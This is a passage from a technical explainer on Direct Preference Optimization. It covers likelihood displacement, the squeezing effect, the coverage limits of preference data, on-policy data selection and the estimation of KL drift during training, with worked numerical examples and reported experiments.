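| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Training Llama to say "Yes" instead of "No" was harmless, even though the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, because that probability moved to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo to say "No" instead of "Never", however, made it more likely to say "Yes". Displacement also occurred with IPO and in models without the initial fine-tuning. It does not require limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or supervised fine-tuning, which were the causes proposed in earlier papers.

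Razin and colleagues trace this shift in probability to how language models represent tokens. A model assigns each token a vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Another token's logit then rises or falls depending on how well its vector aligns with that direction.

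Imagine that each vector is just one number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.3. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.3, so an update that prefers "No" pushes the state in the positive direction. For a step of size 1 along this difference, the logit of "Yes" changes by +0.3, that of "No" by −0.3 and that of "Never" by −0.39. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more on both. What "No" and "Never" have in common, their negative meaning, cancels out of the difference. (Real vectors have thousands of dimensions and training changes them too, which the team's analysis takes into account.)

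For longer answers, the theory leads to a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w.

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, which can happen even when they share few words. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 pairs chosen by this score. Preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and became more likely in low-scoring subsets. Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with few textual differences were responsible for the losses, but ranking pairs by edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in these tests.

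In the most worrying result, safety training with DPO made two models refuse unsafe prompts less often. The team had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two answers to every unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and trained each model on its own answers. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. As in the example with "No" and "Never", training on two similar refusals moved probability towards compliance.

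Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates by less. Both results support the explanation. Because the pairs came from the models being trained, the experiment also shows that a model's own samples are not always safe to train on.

### Squeezing probability into the likeliest answer

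Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose an update only pushes one token down and acts directly on the logits. A gradient step of size η lowers that token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is its probability. The step also raises every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely of these rises the most.

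Here is one such step, with η = 1, for an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D, which was already rare, frees less than one percentage point of probability. But A gains nine points, mostly from B and C, which nobody meant to discourage. Pushing down A instead makes all the other tokens more likely. Offline preference data often consist of text from other models or people that the policy would rarely write, so many of the rejected answers are already unlikely, like D.

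In this simple setting, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens becomes more likely. They describe the rest as trends: low-probability tokens usually lose probability, and the effect is usually stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected token starts with a lower probability.

DPO pushes the preferred answer up as well as pushing the rejected one down. When each answer is a single token, both pushes act on the same distribution, and the terms that cause squeezing cancel. Squeezing therefore cannot explain why OLMo output "Yes", and that result needs an explanation like Razin's. In longer answers, the two pushes act on different distributions once the texts diverge, so these terms may not cancel.

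Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training six small models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from HH or from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers with AI ratings. During DPO, all the kinds of answer they tracked became less likely, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. They also measured sequences made up of the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answer. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The lost probability had gone to whatever was already most probable under the model, which need not be good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some models repeat phrases after such training.

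Another experiment included the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning to make them more probable before DPO. This slowed the squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3, falling to 67% and 54% after six epochs. Adding the rejected answers also changed how much text the model saw during fine-tuning, so slower squeezing may not account for the whole improvement.

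Later papers explain why the effect can build up. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that DPO itself makes rejected answers rarer, so each further push down on them has a larger squeezing effect. DPO's weighting should counteract this, because it gives a small weight to pairs with a large margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that the weighting is often too weak for "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the same downward updates make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and that an optimiser that penalises curvature reduces the effect.

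### When a fall is harmless

A large drop in the probability of a particular text often means little. If every token of a 200-token answer becomes 2% less likely, the whole answer becomes about 57 times less likely, but the model may just be spreading its probability over other good wordings. A drop can also be a correction. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the model's implied chance of that answer winning a comparison is below the true chance, and lowers it when the implied chance is too high.

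Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how likelihood relates to quality in larger models. They trained the 7 and 35 billion parameter versions of Cohere's Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other models on 433 varied prompts. Quality was highest when the preferred answers had a moderate likelihood, and very large gaps in likelihood between preferred and rejected answers were associated with lower quality. A quadratic curve fitted quality against likelihood with about 25% less error than a straight line. This is modest support for a peak, because a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line.

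Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts on two question-answering benchmarks, while somewhat lower likelihood was associated with more varied output and, up to a point, better open-ended answers. How much displacement is acceptable therefore depends on the task.

Shi and colleagues also looked at how the models spread probability over their ten most likely next tokens. With DPO and IPO, the spread widened and then narrowed, and quality often began to fall at about the time it narrowed. This is consistent with squeezing late in training. With the hinge loss, the ten most likely tokens together lost probability and the output became more random, so a policy can also degrade without squeezing.

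Displacement is most likely to be harmless on open-ended requests, where many answers are about equally good. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. The danger is greater when a small change in meaning turns a good answer into a bad one, as with refusals, and when both answers in a pair are of the same kind. Telling these cases apart requires sampling answers from the trained policy and reading them, because the log-probability of the preferred answer doesn't show where the probability went.

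Removing the push away from rejected answers would not necessarily help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of DPO's update separately. On familiar data, the push towards preferred answers had most of the effect, and the push away from rejected answers had no clear benefit. Later in training, however, the push away from rejected answers helped shape the model's behaviour outside the training distribution, which may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

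### A hypothesis from Q-learning

Rafailov and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which treats each token as a separate decision. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the total future reward expected after taking an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that a language model's logits, scaled by β, can always be read as optimal Q-values for some token-by-token reward. In this reading, DPO adjusts the logits so that the corresponding reward agrees with the comparisons.

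The value of a partly written answer then depends on every token that could come next:

V = β log Σ π_ref(a) · exp(u(a)/β),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and u(a) is the reward for token a plus the value of the text after it. Most of those tokens never follow that text in the preference data, so nothing checks their values. Offline reinforcement learning has a well-known problem of this kind, called bootstrapping error: a method overestimates the value of an action it has never seen, and the error spreads back to the steps that lead to it.

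This would also explain why a small β is risky. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 49% each and a third token 2%. All three have a true value of 0, but the third has an estimated value of 1. At β = 1, this error raises V by only 0.03. At β = 0.1, it raises V by 0.61, because V approaches the highest estimated value of any token as β shrinks. One error about a rare token can then make a whole line of text seem much more valuable than it is.

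This explanation is still a hypothesis. Unlike Q-learning algorithms, DPO never computes these values or copies them from one token to another, and the equations hold for any language model, including one that has not been overoptimized. A small β also permits more drift for the ordinary reasons, so the poor results of low-β runs are not evidence for this explanation over the others. Rafailov and colleagues present it as an interpretation and report no experiment that would distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the loss does not constrain unseen answers.

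## How data coverage limits the result, and how to choose the data

The loss does not constrain the probability of answers that were not compared, but this does little harm when the compared answers resemble those the trained policy writes. This resemblance is usually called coverage. Coverage limits what any method can learn from a set of comparisons. Developers can improve it before training because they choose which prompts and answers to compare.

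### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy π with the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[π(y)/π_data(y)],

where π_data is the distribution that the compared answers came from, and the average runs over answers from π. The best possible value is 1, for a policy that writes exactly what the data contain. A policy that always gives one particular answer, which makes up 5% of the data, has a coefficient of 1/0.05 = 20.

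The coefficient limits how wrong a learned reward can be when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of answer y, and let ε² be the mean square of that error over the data. The average error under π is an average over the data with each answer weighted by π/π_data:

E_π|e| = E_data[(π/π_data) · |e|] ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the mean square of the ratio over the data is exactly C(π). The coefficient also equals 1 + χ²(π, π_data), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π_data − 1)² over the data. An error measured on the data can therefore grow, under a new policy, with the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence. A typical error of 0.1 becomes at most 0.14 on average under a policy with a coefficient of 2, but it can reach 1 under a policy with a coefficient of 100. (Huang and colleagues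 state the lemma for differences between rewards, since comparisons reveal nothing else, and their χ² includes a factor of ½.)

The KL divergence can miss poor coverage because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Suppose a policy puts 1% of its probability on an answer that the reference model gives once in a million tries, and otherwise copies the reference model. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, which looks negligible. If the reference model also wrote the data, the coverage coefficient is about 101.

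Theorems about preference training give the number of comparisons a method needs to come within a given distance of some target policy. Under a single-policy guarantee, that number is proportional to the target's coverage coefficient. Under an all-policy guarantee, it is proportional to the largest coefficient of any policy that training could return, so one badly covered policy can make the guarantee useless even when the data cover the target well. A method with a single-policy guarantee performs nearly as well as any well-covered policy, or better, and never much worse than the reference model. Such methods usually rely on pessimism, which means they estimate an answer's value more conservatively when there is less data on it. DPO does not use pessimism, and its known guarantees are all-policy ones.

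These theorems often assume that the reference model generated the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* points out that this is often false in practice. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. When the data comes from other models, a policy can stay close to its reference model and still be far from the data.

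### A hump in four answers

In an example from Huang and colleagues, one prompt has four possible answers, and raters have compared ten pairs of answers sampled from the reference model.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate has swapped the rewards of the two rare answers. Ten comparisons contain 20 sampled answers, and there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that neither rare answer is among them. In that case the true and swapped rewards match the data equally well, so fitting may return the swapped ones.

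DPO's closed-form policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(estimated reward/β) and rescales the products to sum to 1. At β = 0.5, the factors are 2.72 for the first answer, 7.39 for the third and 1 for the others. The products are 1.359, 0.05, 0.369 and 0.4, which add up to 2.179. The average true reward is (0.5 × 1.359 + 1 × 0.05)/2.179 = 0.335. The following table gives the results for other values of β.

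| β | Probability of first answer | Probability of third answer | Estimated score | True score | Drift (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.328 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.335 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.222 | 1.11 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.032 | 2.61 | 17.5 |

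As β shrinks, the estimated score keeps rising, but the true score peaks near β = 0.56 and then collapses. Below about β = 0.29, the policy is worse than the reference model. At first, most of the probability that leaves the worthless fourth answer goes to the first answer, whose estimated reward is correct. But the third answer's factor is the square of the first's, so although the third starts out a tenth as likely as the first, the two become equally likely at β = 0.22.

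At β = 0.1, the first answer has also lost most of its probability. The data contain only the first and fourth answers, and both have become less likely, as preferred and rejected answers often do in real DPO runs.

### Missing information or a poor use of it?

Huang and colleagues ask whether the decline occurs because the data contain too little information or because the algorithm uses the information badly. The example supports both explanations.

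The second answer is the best one, but nothing in the data identifies it. A policy that always gave it would have a coverage coefficient of 20. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of shortage limits every method that samples from a reference model and scores the samples with an imperfect reward model. For a coverage coefficient C of at least 16 and a root-mean-square reward error ε, every such method has cases where it falls short of some policy with that coverage by at least ¼√C · ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25. This bound has the same square root as the lemma above, so a tighter proof could improve the lemma by at most a constant factor.

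The first answer, however, makes up half of the data. Always giving it would score 0.5, well above anything in the table, and that policy has a coverage coefficient of only 2. The comparisons contain enough information to learn a policy that performs about as well, but DPO instead favors an answer that no rater has seen. With the same wrong rewards, χPO, a small modification of DPO, does better and makes the first answer more likely than it was under the reference model.

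The example depends on bad luck. If the fit were equally likely to return either set of rewards, half of the runs would favour the answer that is truly best. The average true score would then be 0.5 × (1 − probability of the fourth answer), which rises steadily towards 0.5 as β falls. Pessimism would protect against the bad half of the runs without improving on that average. With real text the odds are probably worse, because far more of the answers that nobody compared are bad than good.

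A trained policy falls short of the best possible one because the data lack information. But missing information does not explain why a policy becomes worse than the reference model, since the developers already had that model and could have kept it. The algorithm causes this decline, at least when the data cover some policy as good as the reference.

Pessimism also has limits. χPO's single-policy guarantee holds when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for general preferences, which can be circular.

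### Why offline training needs broader data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO and IPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. They use a stricter measure of coverage, the largest value of π/π_ref over all answers instead of the average. They prove that DPO and IPO need this ratio to be bounded for every policy, whereas reinforcement learning needs this only for policies that drift no more than a certain amount from the reference model.

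Their argument against DPO uses three answers, the last of which the reference model never gives. Suppose training has learned the rewards of the first two almost perfectly, but puts both too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, each of these answers is then e^(−0.1) = 0.905 times as likely as it should be. The missing 9.5% of the probability goes to the third answer. At β = 0.01, the same small error would send 63% of the probability there. The reference model's probability for that answer is zero, so the drift is infinite, although the implicit reward is accurate to within 0.01 on everything in the data. (A real language model gives every text some tiny probability, which would make the drift very large instead of infinite.)

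Reinforcement learning avoids this outcome because its penalty is computed on the policy's own answers. The best policy must score at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference model, so its drift from that model cannot exceed 2R/β.

This limit is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 it allows 20 nats of drift, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with bounded drift can still make some answers enormously more likely than the reference model does. Part of the contrast with DPO also comes from assuming a bounded reward model while putting no bound on DPO's implicit reward. They defend this on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise explicit rewards. Text can hardly meet the condition that DPO needs, because if any policy is allowed, the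 largest ratio is at least the number of possible answers. The theorem therefore shows that DPO has no useful worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that DPO usually fails.

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded pairs. It also samples new answers from the current policy and uses them to penalise the KL divergence. Nobody labels the new answers, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network. The team trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

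| Model | Method | Win rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO used the same preference labels as DPO, so its better win rate is evidence that DPO does not make full use of the labels. But a larger β would also reduce drift, and might have given DPO part of the same improvement. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's win rates on TL;DR were still lower than those published for PPO.

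### Whose answers to compare

The most direct way to improve coverage is to compare answers that the model writes, known as on-policy data. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested many training methods on toy problems and full language models. In general, methods that sampled from the current policy, or that pushed down the probability of some answers, did better than offline and maximum-likelihood training. DPO pushes down the probability of some answers but, in its usual form, does not sample from the current policy.

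Adding a modest share of the model's own answers to the training data may be enough to help. Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025) trained the supervised fine-tuned 8B model from Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models built on Llama 3. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and mixed some of the model's own answers into the data. They mainly measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

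| Quality of preferred answers | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Raising the share of on-policy data from 10% to 20% did not improve results, and the quality of the preferred answers mattered more than the mixture. With the better data, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.4% at the 20% share. Pan and colleagues did not try larger shares, because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 paper, had linked heavy use of on-policy data to unstable training.

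Replacing only the rejected answers with fresh samples has a more limited effect. Pan and colleagues show that when the preferred answers are fixed, the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy, and β is small, the DPO update is approximately a supervised update on the preferred answers plus a KL penalty. In their UltraFeedback experiment, this form of online DPO had a 37.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. On a smaller dataset, the two were within 0.3 points.

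Sampling from the model improves coverage, but Razin and colleagues' safety experiment showed that these samples need checking too. The two answers in a pair still have to differ in the respect that matters.

### How good the preferred answers need to be

Developers with a fixed budget can spend it on better preferred answers or on a wider quality gap between preferred and rejected answers. To try to separate the two, Pan and colleagues scored candidate answers to UltraFeedback prompts with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and assembled datasets in which the quality of the preferred answers and the size of the gap varied separately.

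| Change | Mean score of preferred answers | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred answers, wide gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better preferred answers, narrow gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same preferred answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same preferred answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

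Improving the preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap with quality supposedly held constant, but the preferred answers in those comparisons also improved, by 0.6 and 1.4 points of reward. The comparisons with identical preferred answers are the cleaner test, and they suggest that once the gap is clear, making the rejected answers worse is a poor use of money.

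In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) come to almost the opposite conclusion with the same starting model. They hypothesize that a difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even when both answers are worse than what the model already writes. Their baseline was the Tülu 3 preference data, which cover 271,000 prompts. Strong models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. For their own data, they kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without having a judge check the pairs.

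| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred over 1.5B | 63.4 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "prefer the larger model" on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the rule's gave a similar average score of 62.9.

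The team then made 21 datasets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models. Benchmark averages rose as the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers widened, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Gains were smaller when the preferred answers were much weaker than the starting model's own, but preferred answers stronger than its own added little. The two datasets that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's made the model worse than before training, and both preferred and rejected answers lost probability. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid good behaviour because training lowered the probability of rejected answers much better than its own.

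An example adapted from Song and colleagues shows how weak pairs can help. Suppose a model represents three answers at equal steps along a line, from precise to vague, and gives each a probability of one third. Raters compare only the middle and vague answers, and prefer the middle one. An update along that direction might raise the precise answer's logit by 1, leave the middle one's unchanged and lower the vague one's by 1. The probabilities would then be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The precise answer gains the most although raters never compared it, which is an improvement here.

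The same extrapolation can go much too far. In a controlled test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings before DPO to 81 after it, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4. No answer in the preference data had more than three headings, so the data had no examples showing that 81 was too many.

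A formula from Pan and colleagues shows why the effect can be so strong. If preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the result is exactly π_w, the distribution of preferred answers, so the policy is only as good as those answers. At β = 0.1, the ratio of an answer's probability among the preferred answers to its probability among the rejected ones is raised to the tenth power. An answer twice as common among the preferred answers gains a factor of 1,024, whether it is more common because it is good or because it has more headings. DPO can therefore surpass its preferred answers, but it can also amplify superficial features, so developers should look for any that differ between the preferred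 and rejected answers.

In both studies, widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers eventually stopped helping. Their results differ on whether preferred answers better than the model's own are worth buying. This may be because Pan's low-quality answers were well below the starting model's level, where Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains. The two teams used different quality scales, however, so comparing their numbers can't confirm this. Before buying stronger answers, it makes sense to score the starting model's own answers with the same judge used for the preferred and rejected ones. If the preferred answers are already about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones, a small trial should come before any further spending. Neither study measured how quality changed as the model drifted from its starting point, so neither shows that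 better pairs delay the decline in quality.

### Which prompts to include

The coverage coefficient assumes that users send each kind of prompt in the same proportion as it appears in the dataset. If they do not, each ratio must also account for how much more or less common the prompt is in use than in the data. For example, if a kind of request makes up 20% of real use but 1% of the data, its ratio is 20 times larger, even if the data represent the answers to it perfectly.

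Public datasets differ widely in what they cover. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five that developers often use for DPO: TuluDPO and ORPO are general collections, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks. It argues that developers can mix such datasets sensibly only if they know both the quality of the samples and the range of tasks.

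Pan and colleagues showed how much the choice of dataset can matter. Training on the best and worst answers to 4,603 Open Assistant prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 20.9%, but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 72.3%. The same recipe with 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts raised the win rate to 36.5% and the IFEval score to 77.4%. UltraFeedback had different answers and about nine times as many prompts, so variety alone may not explain the difference.

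Adding prompts extends coverage to new kinds of request, while comparing several answers to the same prompt leaves the model less freedom than a single pair does. No experiment here measures how best to divide a fixed budget between the two, but several varied answers per prompt seem safer for requests where a bad answer would have serious consequences.

### Refreshing the pairs between rounds

As training changes the policy's outputs, a fixed dataset covers them less and less well. Developers can correct this by pausing after each round to sample new pairs of responses from the current policy and have them labelled.

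Refreshing the data with pairs sampled from the policy finds answers that the policy overrates sooner than answers that it underrates. In the four-answer example, the policy at β = 0.5 gives the overrated third answer 17% of the time, up from 5%. If developers sampled ten new pairs from it, that answer would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 64% under the reference model, and raters would then start to correct the error. The underrated second answer has become rarer, so its chance of appearing has fallen from 64% to 37%.

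Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this process for a simple class of policies with Bradley–Terry preferences. If the first batch is large enough, each update improves the policy's coverage of the target, which makes the next batch more informative. Let K measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and let ε be the acceptable error. Any method that uses only answers from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons that grows as K/ε². With refreshed pairs, the number grows as K log(1/ε), plus a term in 1/ε² that is not multiplied by K. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the first method needs 100,000 comparisons and the refreshed method needs a few thousand. The refreshed method still needs a first batch of about K, so it won't work if the starting policy almost never writes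 good answers.

They tested this on TL;DR with a small Pythia model at β = 0.1. A larger reward model labelled the pairs, and GPT-5 mini judged the summaries. One version of DPO trained for five rounds with new pairs each round, and the other trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. Across five repetitions of the experiment, the version with new pairs kept improving, while the version with fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch. The version with new pairs also received five times as many labels, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference.

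With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts, the benefit was clear but smaller. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds, while three epochs of offline DPO reached 41.3%. But offline DPO did slightly better on TruthfulQA, with 57.2% against 55.5%.

Kim and colleagues advise keeping the original reference model when refreshing the pairs. If each round instead measures drift from the previous round's policy and learns the same reward again, the exponential factors multiply, so five rounds at β = 0.1 produce the policy that a single round would give at β = 0.02. They found that the win rate of REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and resets the reference each round, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned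 was still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%. These differences are small, but they match the prediction.

The theory also suggests how to divide the labelling budget among rounds. Under an extra assumption about how quickly coverage improves, the largest batches should come in the first rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when precision matters. Another proposal draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set chosen to cover every direction in which answers can differ. In theory this needs only two rounds, but it requires a list of features for every possible answer, so for language models it is better treated as a reason to mix deliberately varied answers with fresh samples.

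In every version of this procedure, the policy learns the faults of the person or model that labels the new pairs. Kim and colleagues assume an exact labeller and note that otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. If an AI judge favours long answers, the policy will learn that bias more efficiently from new pairs than it did from old ones.

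## Measuring drift and true quality during a run

A training log usually contains the loss, the margin and the accuracy, computed on the dataset's answers. Overoptimization affects the answers that the policy writes, so developers need to sample new answers from each checkpoint to detect it. They can use one set of prompts to measure both how far the policy has drifted and whether its answers have improved.

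### Estimating drift from samples

To measure drift, developers generate answers from the policy and compute the log-probability of every token under both the policy and the reference model. They subtract the reference model's figure from the policy's, sum the differences over each answer, and average the sums over all answers. This estimate is unbiased. The sum for a single answer can be negative, so a small sample early in training can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative.

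Other estimators try to reduce the noise. The best known, often called k3, comes from a blog post by John Schulman and adds a correction to each log-ratio:

k3 = log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1.

The correction averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 is also unbiased. Unlike the correction, k3 is never negative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that people often prefer k3 in practice for its lower variance. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell tested it on a small GPT-2 model they trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They generated 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts, which let them see how much an estimate from one answer per prompt would vary.

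| Estimator | Quantity averaged | Estimated drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | log-ratio of the whole answer | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| k3 on whole answers | log-ratio plus the correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Exact per token | KL over the full vocabulary at each position, summed | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

On whole answers, k3 was far noisier than the plain estimate. At a drift of 6.76 nats, a typical answer has a π_ref/π ratio of about 0.001, yet the ratio must average 1. That average depends on rare answers with very large ratios, which in this experiment were often negative reviews that were likely under the original model. A sample that misses these answers gives an estimate up to 1 nat too low. Amini and colleagues instead attribute the bias they observed to numerical instability. Software often applies k3 to each token separately. The ratios for single tokens usually stay closer to 1, so the problem should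 be much milder.

The exact per-token method computes the full KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, instead of using the log-ratio of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. In their test, it roughly halved the variance, so it needed about half as many answers for the same precision. It requires the full next-token probabilities from both models but no extra sampling.

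A third estimator, half the squared log-ratio, works only when the log-ratio is small. For a whole answer with a log-ratio of 20, it gives 200 nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that it had a smaller error than the plain estimate with few samples, but that its bias dominated the error with many.

A KL estimator that works well for logging may not work well in the loss. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the plain estimate gives a gradient that averages to zero, so adding it to the loss does not restrain the policy. Differentiating k3 penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The squared estimate is biased, but it gives the correct gradient when applied to whole answers. The choice of estimator matters for methods such as HyPO that add a sampled KL penalty to DPO.

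Reusing an earlier checkpoint's answers to reduce sampling rarely works. In principle, one can weight each old answer by how much more likely the new policy is to write it than the old one, but *A Comedy of Estimators* warns that these weights have high variance for long answers. Suppose each token's log-weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the others. The total log-weight of a 200-token answer then has a variance of 8. If that total is roughly normal, 10,000 old answers give about as precise an estimate as three new ones (10,000 × e⁻⁸).

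### Length and temperature

The drift of a whole answer is the expected sum of the drifts at its tokens. A 40-token summary that drifts by 0.5 nats per token and a 400-token reply that drifts by 0.05 nats per token both have a total drift of 20 nats, although the summary's wording has changed far more. If training doubles the length of the answers and the drift per token stays the same, the total drift also doubles. A log should therefore include the drift per answer, the average length and the drift per token.

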